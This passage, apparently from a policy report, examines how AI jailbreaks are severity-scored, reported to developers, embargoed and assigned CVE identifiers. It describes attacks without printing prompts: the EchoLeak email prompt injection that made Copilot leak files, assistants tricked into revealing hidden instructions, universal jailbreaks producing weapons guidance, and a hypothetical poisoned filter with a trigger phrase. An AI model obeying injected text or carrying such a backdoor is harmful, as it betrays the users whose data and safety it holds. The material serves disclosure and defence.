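While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that the government do the rating. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge it on four axes. "Universality" is how many requests and domains the jailbreak works for, and "unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. "Depth" is whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task.

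Anthropic preferred a scale written by the industry. When it announced Fable 5's return, it said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. One of these partners had reported the jailbreak, so it was helping to decide how future ones would be rated.

In July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

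Assessors start with capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, they score three more axes, add up all four scores, and use a table to convert the sum into a band.

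They may then raise the result but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The table matches the parts of the two scales and gives the ends of the Forum's 0-to-3 range for each part.

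| What assessors judge | Anthropic's name | The Forum's name | 0 on the Forum's scale | 3 on the Forum's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | No improvement | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Range of tasks | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work |
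| Human effort needed | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack |
| Difficulty of getting the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the first two parts as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds the two groups to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better than they do. The developer should still handle a jailbreak with zero gain under its ordinary policies and security ratings.

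The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. It also plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari's *Explained* (2026).

### Why a score needs a date

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used logging software Log4j, to illustrate the effect of measuring gain. Researchers discovered it in November 2021 and Apache released a patch in December, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. An estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, and Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

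If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, they would have gained a way into a large share of the world's computers. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability at the time, so the jailbreak gets a high score for capability gain and the assessors go on to the other axes.

Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker's capability gain is zero. Scoring stops and the rating is CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

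A jailbreak's severity rating can become outdated because it measures the attacker's advantage, which disappears once everyone else has the same ability. By contrast, the Log4Shell vulnerability still has a CVSS score of 10 because that score measures what the bug allows on an unpatched machine.

A jailbreak's severity rating can also rise without any change to the model. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the highest score. If a registry publishes a working prompt, the rating in its entry could therefore become too low.

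For these reasons, a published score needs the assessment date, the version of the scheme, and a list of the tools and models that the assessors used for comparison. JEF's cap on the number of models, for example, was 10 in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, an earlier account of the formula, and is now 31. If the seven affected models in the worked example were counted out of 31, the score would drop from 6.95 to 6.24. The earlier account also gave a score of 6.77 for nearly the same example, although its own terms add up to 6.93.

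JEF's test topics have also changed. It began with four scoring modules, including one on censorship of the Tiananmen Square protests, and now has seven, according to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026). 0DIN includes a JEF score with every vulnerability it discloses, so readers who compare an old entry with a new one need to know which tests produced each score.

Choosing the comparison tools is harder than recording the date. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. One difficulty is whether to include other models that attackers have jailbroken. FAR.AI found that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none on Fable 5. If jailbroken models count as existing tools, one company's weak safeguards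 lower the ratings of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. The lower ratings may correctly reflect the attacker's options, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could give its own jailbreaks a low priority because the others hadn't fixed theirs.

### Who does the grading

Amazon's jailbreak finding took Anthropic's model offline, but the jailbreak would probably be rated only CJS-0 (informational) on Anthropic's scale, since Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could do the same things. That rating may well be right, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company writes the scale, chooses the comparison and runs the tests with its own product at stake.

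Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes this objection and compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own scoring system. Anthropic's rule that judgement may only raise a score helps a little, because nobody can use judgement to lower an embarrassing total. But a scorer could still underrate capability gain at the start, where a zero ends the assessment.

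Self-grading is already common for ordinary software, now that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score. But CVSS assessors answer questions about specific code, and another expert can usually check the answers. To check a capability gain, an outsider needs the jailbreak, access to the affected model and enough expertise to judge whether the output would help a professional attacker.

Resilient Cyber favors having an independent standards group maintain the scale, ideally the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) group at OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits the bias. AIVSS covers a wider range of AI vulnerabilities, with an initial focus on agents, and its members include people from NIST, CISA and several AI companies, among them Anthropic.

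Independent testers could also help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan (2026) opened a public tracker of AI risks on 1 December. It pays for the tracker's evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, but it also does private evaluations for AI companies. FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's tracker both compare models, so neither replaces a second opinion on a particular report.

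The most useful outside check would be to repeat the capability-gain test, because gain affects the score more than any other factor and gives the developer the most room to be lenient. The developer could propose the full score, and CAISI or another body with access to the prompts could run the same tasks on the comparison models.

### What the scores still miss

Both new scales cover only cyberattacks. The idea of capability gain might also apply to chemical or biological weapons, where it matters whether a model tells people more than they could find in a library. It works badly for some other harms. If a jailbreak gets an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person, the victim is still harmed even if other tools can make them too. JEF covers more subjects, but it ranks them by breadth and detail without considering how much harm each one does.

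The weights also lack evidence. 0DIN explains that reaching several vendors should count for more than reaching several models from one vendor, but it presents no data to support choosing 0.25 and 0.15 over any other pair. Adding up scores creates a similar problem for the other two schemes, because points for an easily found technique can make up for a modest gain.

People in software security have had longer to find the problems with severity scores. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking at random. It also reports that a CISA directive has replaced CVSS-based patching rules with a method that considers more of the circumstances. Another system, EPSS, uses data on real attacks to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a given vulnerability within 30 days. Fitting a similar model for jailbreaks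 would require a large record of which ones attackers went on to use.

Severity also depends heavily on how the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so its score can only be a starting point. Resilient Cyber doubts that most organisations will adjust the score to their own set-up, since most never did so with CVSS.

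JEF has no term for a jailbreak's success rate. Two jailbreaks that affect the same models and subjects with equally detailed outputs get the same score, even if one works every time and the other on 6% of attempts. The Forum's four components don't include success rate either, although an unreliable jailbreak may need more human steering and so lose points for ease of deployment.

Anthropic comes closest. Its June outline scores a jailbreak low on ease of weaponization if it takes many retries, and its July draft lowers the capability gain score if an expert has to pick out the few outputs that work. Both rules assume that a person does the repeating and sorting, but a script can make dozens of attempts unattended. If the attacker can also test the outputs automatically, for example by running the code against a practice machine, a low success rate does little to stop them.

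Including the success rate in the total would also hide it, because readers couldn't tell a reliable jailbreak with modest effects from an unreliable one that does serious damage. It would be better to print the rate, the number of attempts and the configuration next to the severity score.

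## Reporting a flaw to the developers it affects

The researcher who found the file-sharing bug had one company to tell, and that company published an address for security reports. The researcher who tested the email assistant has more trouble deciding whom to tell, because the company selling it may have built it on another developer's model, and the same attack may work on other products that use that model. If she had found a jailbreak instead, it might work on models from several competing developers, and some of those developers don't accept jailbreak reports.

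### Finding a channel

Even specialists have trouble finding the right form for reporting an AI flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran four of them for their own products. The other eight covered any company's systems and came from security coordinators, incident databases and bodies such as the OECD. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and groups that handle reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and fewer still knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

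Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Nine offered a way to make a report public, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. OpenAI's security bounty had the shortest form, with 7 fields, and MITRE's form for attacks on AI had the longest, with 53. Someone reporting one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security bounty and CERT/CC would have had to fill in at least 30 required fields, often repeating the same information.

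Despite their length, most forms omitted details that developers need. Developers said they want to know the model's version and how the reporter reached it. For example, people can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Developers also want to know where the reporter was, because legal duties differ between countries. Most forms identified the system only by the model's name. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgently a company has to act.

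### What five developers accept

The terms for reporting jailbreaks vary widely, even within one company. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. It has no NDA, according to an essay in AI Frontiers by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI.

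The table lists the terms of the Fable 5 programme and of the other four companies as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them on 3 August 2026.

| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Confidentiality | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (biology) | Private bounty, by application | NDA, which still applies after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks) | Unpaid programme for Fable 5, open to anyone | No NDA, but the researcher agrees the publication date with Anthropic | Allowed |
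| OpenAI (biology) | Private bounty, by application | NDA on prompts, outputs, findings and communications | Unclear |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No jailbreak programme | No jailbreak programme |
| Meta | Outside the scope of its security reporting | No jailbreak programme | No jailbreak programme |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for safety problems | No jailbreak programme | No jailbreak programme |

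In its general bug bounty terms of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from rewards but asks people to email them with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains the same request with a different email address. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that yields help with weapons. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but it isn't clear that the promise covers jailbreaks sent to either address.

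Google says it has no such programme because jailbreaks are a long-term problem that needs people from several disciplines, so it relies on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's tools, which let a user press "thumbs down" and label an answer unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. Neither tool has a place to describe the method used to get the answer, and Google doesn't promise to act on reports from either. A company that receives only the bad answer might block that answer and leave the jailbreak working.

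### A report that got no reply

Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak that worked on models from more than one company. In October 2025 he reported it to SpaceXAI, then called xAI. The company's bounty terms excluded model problems and directed reports of them to a safety address, so he sent his there. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including a redacted one with step-by-step guidance for a highly destructive chemical weapon. By his account in AI Frontiers, he received only an automated response.

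SpaceXAI may have fixed the problem without answering him, but he had no way of knowing, so he couldn't judge whether it was safe to discuss the jailbreak in public.

Reporting a flaw is easier for people with contacts at the developers. Gleave's organisation tests unreleased models for several developers, and he knows staff at others. He reports that the companies listen to him, but that they dispute how serious the findings are, choose their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Both men found that they had to contact people they knew on the right teams, which most outside researchers can't do.

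Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may fail to acknowledge reports out of fear of lawsuits, as well as from overwork. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could later help people sue the developer for negligence. That incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't present a case in which a company ignored a report because of it.

### What to send

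The email researcher can save the company a lot of work by sending the configuration, definition of a failure and counts she has already recorded. She should add the date and the exact message she used. If the product shows a session identifier, she should include it so that engineers can look up the logs. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, with steps to reproduce it, its possible effects and any plans to publish. She should also list everyone else she has told.

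For a jailbreak, the developer needs the full prompt but not a full set of dangerous answers. The reporter can redact the harmful details, as Barton-Cooper did, because the developer's staff can reproduce them.

Researchers should read a bounty programme's terms before submitting anything. Those who join Anthropic's biology bounty can't disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, and the terms make no exception for telling other developers whose models share it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position under both companies' NDAs legally ambiguous. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models would be wise to get written permission to tell the other developers, or to tell them first.

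Even Anthropic's more open rules for ordinary vulnerabilities leave it unclear how much a researcher may tell other developers. The company encourages researchers to report separately to each affected organisation, but it also asks them not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party until it agrees. When the same prompt works on every developer's model, reporting it to one developer reveals the flaw in the others' models. It is probably safest to tell each company only what its own model did.

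### One form for several recipients

To reduce this repeated work, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the person answers no to the question about abuse material, the other two answers determine whether they are reporting a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions come next. The email researcher, who attacked only her own test account, would answer no, yes and no. She would then see questions about a possible attacker, which someone whose medical chatbot had quoted the wrong dose would not see.

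A report has only six required fields: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the type of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details are optional. Reporters with more information can fill in up to 30 fields, including statistical evidence and steps to reproduce the failure.

This design is a compromise between the people the team consulted who find flaws, who wanted a short form, and those who receive reports, who wanted detail. The form asks separately about harm to individual users and harm to society because researchers pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to each user but a great deal across society. The team also renamed the "policy violations" section "potential policy violations" in response to feedback that the original heading sounded as if the reporter were confessing to something.

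The finished report is a JSON-LD file. JSON is a common format for data stored as labelled items, such as a version number or a severity. JSON-LD links the labels to shared definitions, so that software at different organisations can match labels that mean the same thing. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the formats that CERT/CC and several databases use.

A report can use standard labels and still contain inaccurate information. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report about someone extracting hidden parts of OpenAI models. Its field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description names two other models, ada and babbage. A program that sorted reports by the system field would miss ada and babbage.

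When the form is complete, the reporter can download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't store it by default. The reporter can also have FLARE-AI send the report to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases, through a direct software connection or an official email address. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, so a report about a particular model would normally go to that model's developer.

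Longpre and colleagues haven't yet shown that any of this leads to more reports or faster fixes. They had security researchers use early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, then fixed what the researchers found confusing. Those sessions are evidence that people can use the form. The team leaves for future research how many more people would report a flaw because of it, how long a company would take to process a report, and whether companies would coordinate better. Most of the organisations the team consulted were in North America and Europe.

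Companies could even end up worse off. If one click sends a report to twenty organisations, each may receive more reports it can't use, and security teams are already overloaded. FLARE-AI also can't make anyone answer, and a report that reaches a developer by email may end up in the same inbox as Barton-Cooper's did.

### Material that is illegal to possess

The question about child sexual abuse material is included because the usual advice on evidence is dangerous to follow for such material. In many places, possessing such an image is a crime whatever the reason, and the law may treat synthetic images the same way. A researcher who took a screenshot as proof, or attached it to an email, could commit an offence and spread the material further. She also shouldn't measure a success rate by repeating the attempt, since each success would create more of the material.

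If the reporter answers yes, FLARE-AI stops the report and explains which authorities to contact. Child-safety experts named the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain as examples. The reporter should follow the authority's instructions on whether and how to submit evidence, because rules differ by country.

The developer still needs to learn that its model can produce such material. Some of the experts suggested a second report that identifies the model and flags the risk but contains no images or prompts and little or no free text. The experts also warned that people might file the problem under "harms to children" or "human rights" and miss a warning attached only to "sexualization", so the team made all three categories trigger the guidance.

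Few other systems help with this. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems and credited only the AI Incident Database with guidance in its reporting process, though Google's security programme sends researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

### How long to keep quiet

With ordinary software, an embargo usually ends when the patch is ready, but there are good reasons to keep some details of a jailbreak secret for longer. Anyone can paste a published prompt into a chatbot, and one company's fix doesn't protect users of another company's model. People who downloaded a vulnerable model may never replace it. Detailed weapon instructions also stay dangerous after every model has stopped giving them. Anthropic's secret list of biology questions deserves protection too, because it could show an attacker which information the company most wants to withhold.

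But the NDAs cover much more than prompts, dangerous outputs and test questions. Under the biology programme, Anthropic lets participants say they took part but not that they found jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Governments and customers therefore can't learn from the participants how often the safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these terms do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and doubts that anyone should sign an NDA to point out an organisation's faults.

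Strict terms may also lead people to publish flaws instead of reporting them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks post them on X, where attackers can use them before any developer has responded. They quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the NDA was a lot to ask. The evidence that NDAs deter capable researchers is anecdotal, and some people would post their discoveries for attention whatever the terms.

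OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds a flaw in someone else's product. Its policy allows it to inform coordinators, government agencies or the public without the supplier's consent in certain circumstances. A leaked weapons jailbreak could do more damage than many software bugs, which might justify stricter rules but doesn't obviously justify indefinite silence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited embargo. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. Under older norms in software security, such a period was typically a few months. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers straight away. The limited embargo seems the better arrangement, since it keeps the most dangerous details secret without letting a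 company hide that its safeguards failed.

The period is harder to set when several companies share a jailbreak. Suppose five developers each have an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of one another. The chance that all five are ready on day 90 is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

A researcher may find a prompt that triggers the same flaw in five companies' models. If she waits until all five are ready, the slowest company sets the publication date, and one that never replies can prevent publication for good. Publishing the prompt when the first company is ready exposes the users of the other four. A sensible compromise is to tell all five on the same day, give them the same deadline, and publish only a general description when the deadline arrives.

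The deadline can be flexible. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it may publish details sooner if they are already public or would help defenders stop an attack in progress. It may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to install or affects an unusually large number of systems. Researchers reporting jailbreaks could adjust their deadlines for the same reasons, and list those reasons in their first message so that the company knows in advance what could change the deadline.

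### When nobody answers, or too many companies need to

A researcher who gets no reply can first try another address at the same company. If that fails, she can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which accepts reports about any company's products and allows anonymity. CERT/CC has handled jailbreaks that affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and other services at once. In its public note, it judged the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but more worrying because so many services shared them. It also reported that several suppliers had provided statements and changed their services.

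The case shows that a jailbreak researcher can reach several developers through an existing institution, CERT/CC. But CERT/CC depends on the companies to cooperate, and its staff may lack the expertise to judge every model answer about chemistry or biology.

Researchers can also report a flaw through a commercial intermediary such as 0DIN, which passes reports to the affected suppliers. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, and advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to paying customers. Early access may help those customers protect their systems, but it also means that more people know about the flaw during the embargo. A researcher should therefore ask who the customers are before submitting a dangerous prompt.

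Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member companies, which could spread a warning quickly without making it public. But outsiders can't tell how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish that information. The agreement also doesn't help developers that haven't joined.

### Protection for the person who reports

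Testing a model for dangerous answers often breaks the developer's usage policy, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation. Many security programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against someone who tests in good faith and follows the rules.

Anthropic's safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks. The company offers it for research that follows its disclosure policy, but the policy's scope excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic invites jailbreak reports in the same document, so suing someone for sending one would look odd, but a cautious researcher may still want a clearer promise. One company's safe harbour also can't stop another company, or a prosecutor, from taking action over the same jailbreak.

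Developers could fix part of this problem with little effort by extending their existing promises to cover good-faith tests of models. Longpre and colleagues call such protection essential and acknowledge that a better reporting form doesn't settle who is legally at risk.

### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. Researchers would submit reports at any time of year, after an identity check. The clearinghouse would grade each report against a common standard, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It could also host shared examples that companies could use to train their filters. When the embargo ended, it would release statistics on how often each model failed and how long the fixes took, pay the researchers a bounty and help them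 publish under their own names.

CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US agencies it wants to rate jailbreaks. The two agencies would also receive reports, share information across government and decide when to authorise public disclosure. Government experts can handle classified information and may be better able to judge a jailbreak involving weapons. But the Fable 5 dispute gives developers reason to be nervous about reporting to the state, and researchers in other countries may not want an American intelligence agency to control publication.

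An independent body would need protection from companies that disliked its grades, because the participating developers would fund the bounties. Its identity checks would exclude people who will only report anonymously. A central store of working jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for thieves.

FLARE-AI avoids the last problem by not storing reports. But this also means it can't do most of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a clearinghouse, such as following up with a company that hasn't replied or publishing how long each company took. They describe it as a first step because it can send reports into CERT/CC's existing process. Someone would still have to track each report until every developer had replied.

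## When an AI failure qualifies for a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier would make a reported flaw easier to track across companies. But the CVE program assigns identifiers only to what it considers vulnerabilities, and many AI failures don't qualify.

### What the rules require

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon separates the parts, so readers can disagree about whether the second adds anything to the first. The answer matters a lot in deciding whether a jailbreak qualifies.

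The CVE definition of a vulnerability used to be narrower. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* still quotes an older version of the rules, which placed the weakness in "the computational logic (e.g., code)". The current definition requires only that the weakness be in a product, which leaves room for faults in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to calculate its output.

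CNAs also may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. They have to ask the same questions about a chatbot as about a file-sharing server:

1. Is the product available to the public, or was it ever?
2. Does the failure have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access?
3. Does one of the program's exclusions cover it?
4. Is the vulnerability already public, or does someone intend to publish it?

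Under the CVE rules, an identifier requires reasonable evidence of a vulnerability but no minimum attack success rate. A prompt injection that forwards an inbox in 6% of attempts could get an identifier, although it would fall short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. The supplier doesn't need to have a fix for an identifier to be assigned.

If the supplier is a CNA for its own products, it gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Under a rule added in August, it loses that chance if people can request an identifier only under terms that interfere with publishing the record. A developer that joined the program would therefore lose the first chance to assign if it routed every request through a bug bounty with an NDA.

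### A model file that exposes a server's memory

The security company Cyera found that Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, did not properly check the sizes stated inside a model file. A specially made file could cause Ollama to read memory unrelated to the model, including access keys, system prompts and pieces of other users' conversations.

This case easily qualifies. Ollama is publicly available, the attacker gets confidential data, no exclusion applies, and Cyera wanted the vulnerability given an identifier and published. The model doesn't have to misbehave. If a model file contained ordinary malicious code, the file would get no identifier, because under the rules general-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability. A program that ran the code when it opened the file could still get one.

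*「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由”*, published by the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), draws on an account by the security company Echo to describe a delay in assigning a CVE identifier to a flaw in Ollama. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw fairly quickly after Cyera reported it, but they didn't present the release as a security update. Cyera then asked MITRE for an identifier, and the request stayed open for months. During that time, scanners and vulnerability feeds didn't show the flaw, so teams that relied on them had no way to find their affected machines. Many teams put off the update because nothing marked it as urgent. Ollama has no built-in login, and about 300,000 copies may have been reachable from the internet.

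Cyera eventually turned to Echo, a CNA. Echo checked the fix, assigned CVE-2026-7482 and withdrew the request to MITRE so that the flaw wouldn't get two numbers.

This account comes from Echo and reflects well on Echo, and @IT doesn't report how many updates were late or how many attacks occurred during the gap. A security notice from Ollama's developers would also have warned many people, even without a CVE identifier. But the fix existed the whole time, and administrators had no reason to hurry to install it. When a vulnerability is already public, the current rules give the first CNA 72 hours to respond and a replacement CNA another 72 hours to assign an identifier. These limits don't apply to a vulnerability that its finder is keeping private, which can wait much longer.

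### An email that gives an assistant orders

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. They named it EchoLeak. A stranger could send the employee an email, and if Copilot later retrieved it while answering a question, its text could cause Copilot to leak private information to the stranger without the employee clicking on anything.

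In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace the failure to a missing boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Copilot had the right to read company files that the stranger did not. It put the stranger's email into the same prompt as the employee's question and documents, where the email could act as an instruction with the employee's access rights. Aim Security called this an "LLM Scope Violation". Microsoft had filters for suspicious emails and outgoing links, but the attack got past them.

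The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier because it let an outsider read confidential files. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 and published it in June 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that Microsoft had fixed the service on its own servers before publication, so customers had nothing to install. Field Effect reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

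The record's format fits a hosted service awkwardly. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability database's copy of the record, has only a dash in the field for the affected version, so a reader can't tell from it when Copilot stopped being vulnerable. The record does carry a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. In November 2026 the page still showed an EPSS estimate of about a 7% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the service 18 months earlier.

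The severity scores also differ. Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 (critical), and the NVD rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft thought the damage spread beyond Copilot and that the attack slightly harmed integrity, but the NVD's analysts disagreed on both points.

Prompt injection in software that customers install can produce a more ordinary record. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the code-hosting product GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The record gives exact version ranges, so a customer on 17.6.4 can see that 17.6.5 is not affected.

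### A name for the type of mistake

CWE-1427 is the weakness entry for products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted it in 2024. The entry lets people group GitLab's flaw with similar ones in unrelated products. It attributes the weakness mainly to how the product assembles its prompts, but also lists training as a stage where the weakness can arise.

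According to CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from a Luxembourg incident-response centre, a different entry may fit better than this one if the root cause is jailbreaking, or if the product wrongly trusted text from a third party. EchoLeak is arguably a case of misplaced trust, and Microsoft filed it under CWE-74, an entry for injection attacks of all kinds.

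CIRCL's page listed 29 CVE records under CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026, a tiny share of the catalogue. The count is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, because a search for CWE-1427 would miss EchoLeak.

### A chatbot that gives forbidden instructions

The jailbroken chatbot that gives out nerve-agent instructions is a public product, but its answer causes none of the harms in the first half of the definition. The jailbreak can qualify only under the second half, as a violation of a security policy.

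A researcher could argue that a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons violates a security policy, because it defeats safeguards the developer built to enforce a written policy against such help. A CNA could answer that the developer's policy governs acceptable use, whereas a security policy protects a system from attackers. The CVE rules leave this to the CNAs, who must use their own judgement about what violates a security policy.

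An exclusion that the CVE program revised in August makes a refusal more likely. It advises CNAs not to count the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. The clause doesn't mention AI, but it fits a classifier that blocks most dangerous requests and misses a few. It makes exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in a technique's implementation. If a classifier crashed on a malformed file and let everything through until the next restart, the crash could qualify for an identifier as an ordinary bug.

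Other rules favor assigning an identifier. If the developer calls a jailbreak a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree. A CNA that can't decide after an honest effort should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem under one name. Two CNAs could therefore follow the rules and still reach opposite decisions about the same jailbreak. If CNAs did assign identifiers to a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models, it would probably need five, because products that don't share the vulnerable code should normally get separate ones.

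Disclosing secret text can make an AI failure qualify for a CVE identifier. In OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant, a logged-in user could get the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The security company VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 in November and gave it a CVSS 3.1 score of 4.3 (medium). This assistant broke its developer's rules too, but VulnCheck also scored the disclosure as a small loss of confidentiality.

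### A model with poisoned weights

Suppose a company offers a spam filter as a free download, and an attacker slips doctored examples into its training data. The filter then works normally, except that it lets through any message containing a phrase the attacker chose.

The filter is a public product, and the attacker can now bypass a defence that customers rely on. Under the CVE rules, a product that someone has modified to become malicious, for example with a backdoor, may count as a vulnerability, even though malicious code itself can't get an identifier. The CNA decides whether it counts. A model that its own author had built to be malicious would be closer to plain malicious code and would probably get no identifier.

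In some ways poisoned weights suit the CVE system better than a hosted chatbot does. A downloaded weights file doesn't change, customers can check whether they have the bad copy, and the company can replace it with a clean one. The poisoning is hard to discover, though, because the filter passes ordinary tests.

### Guidance that is still a draft

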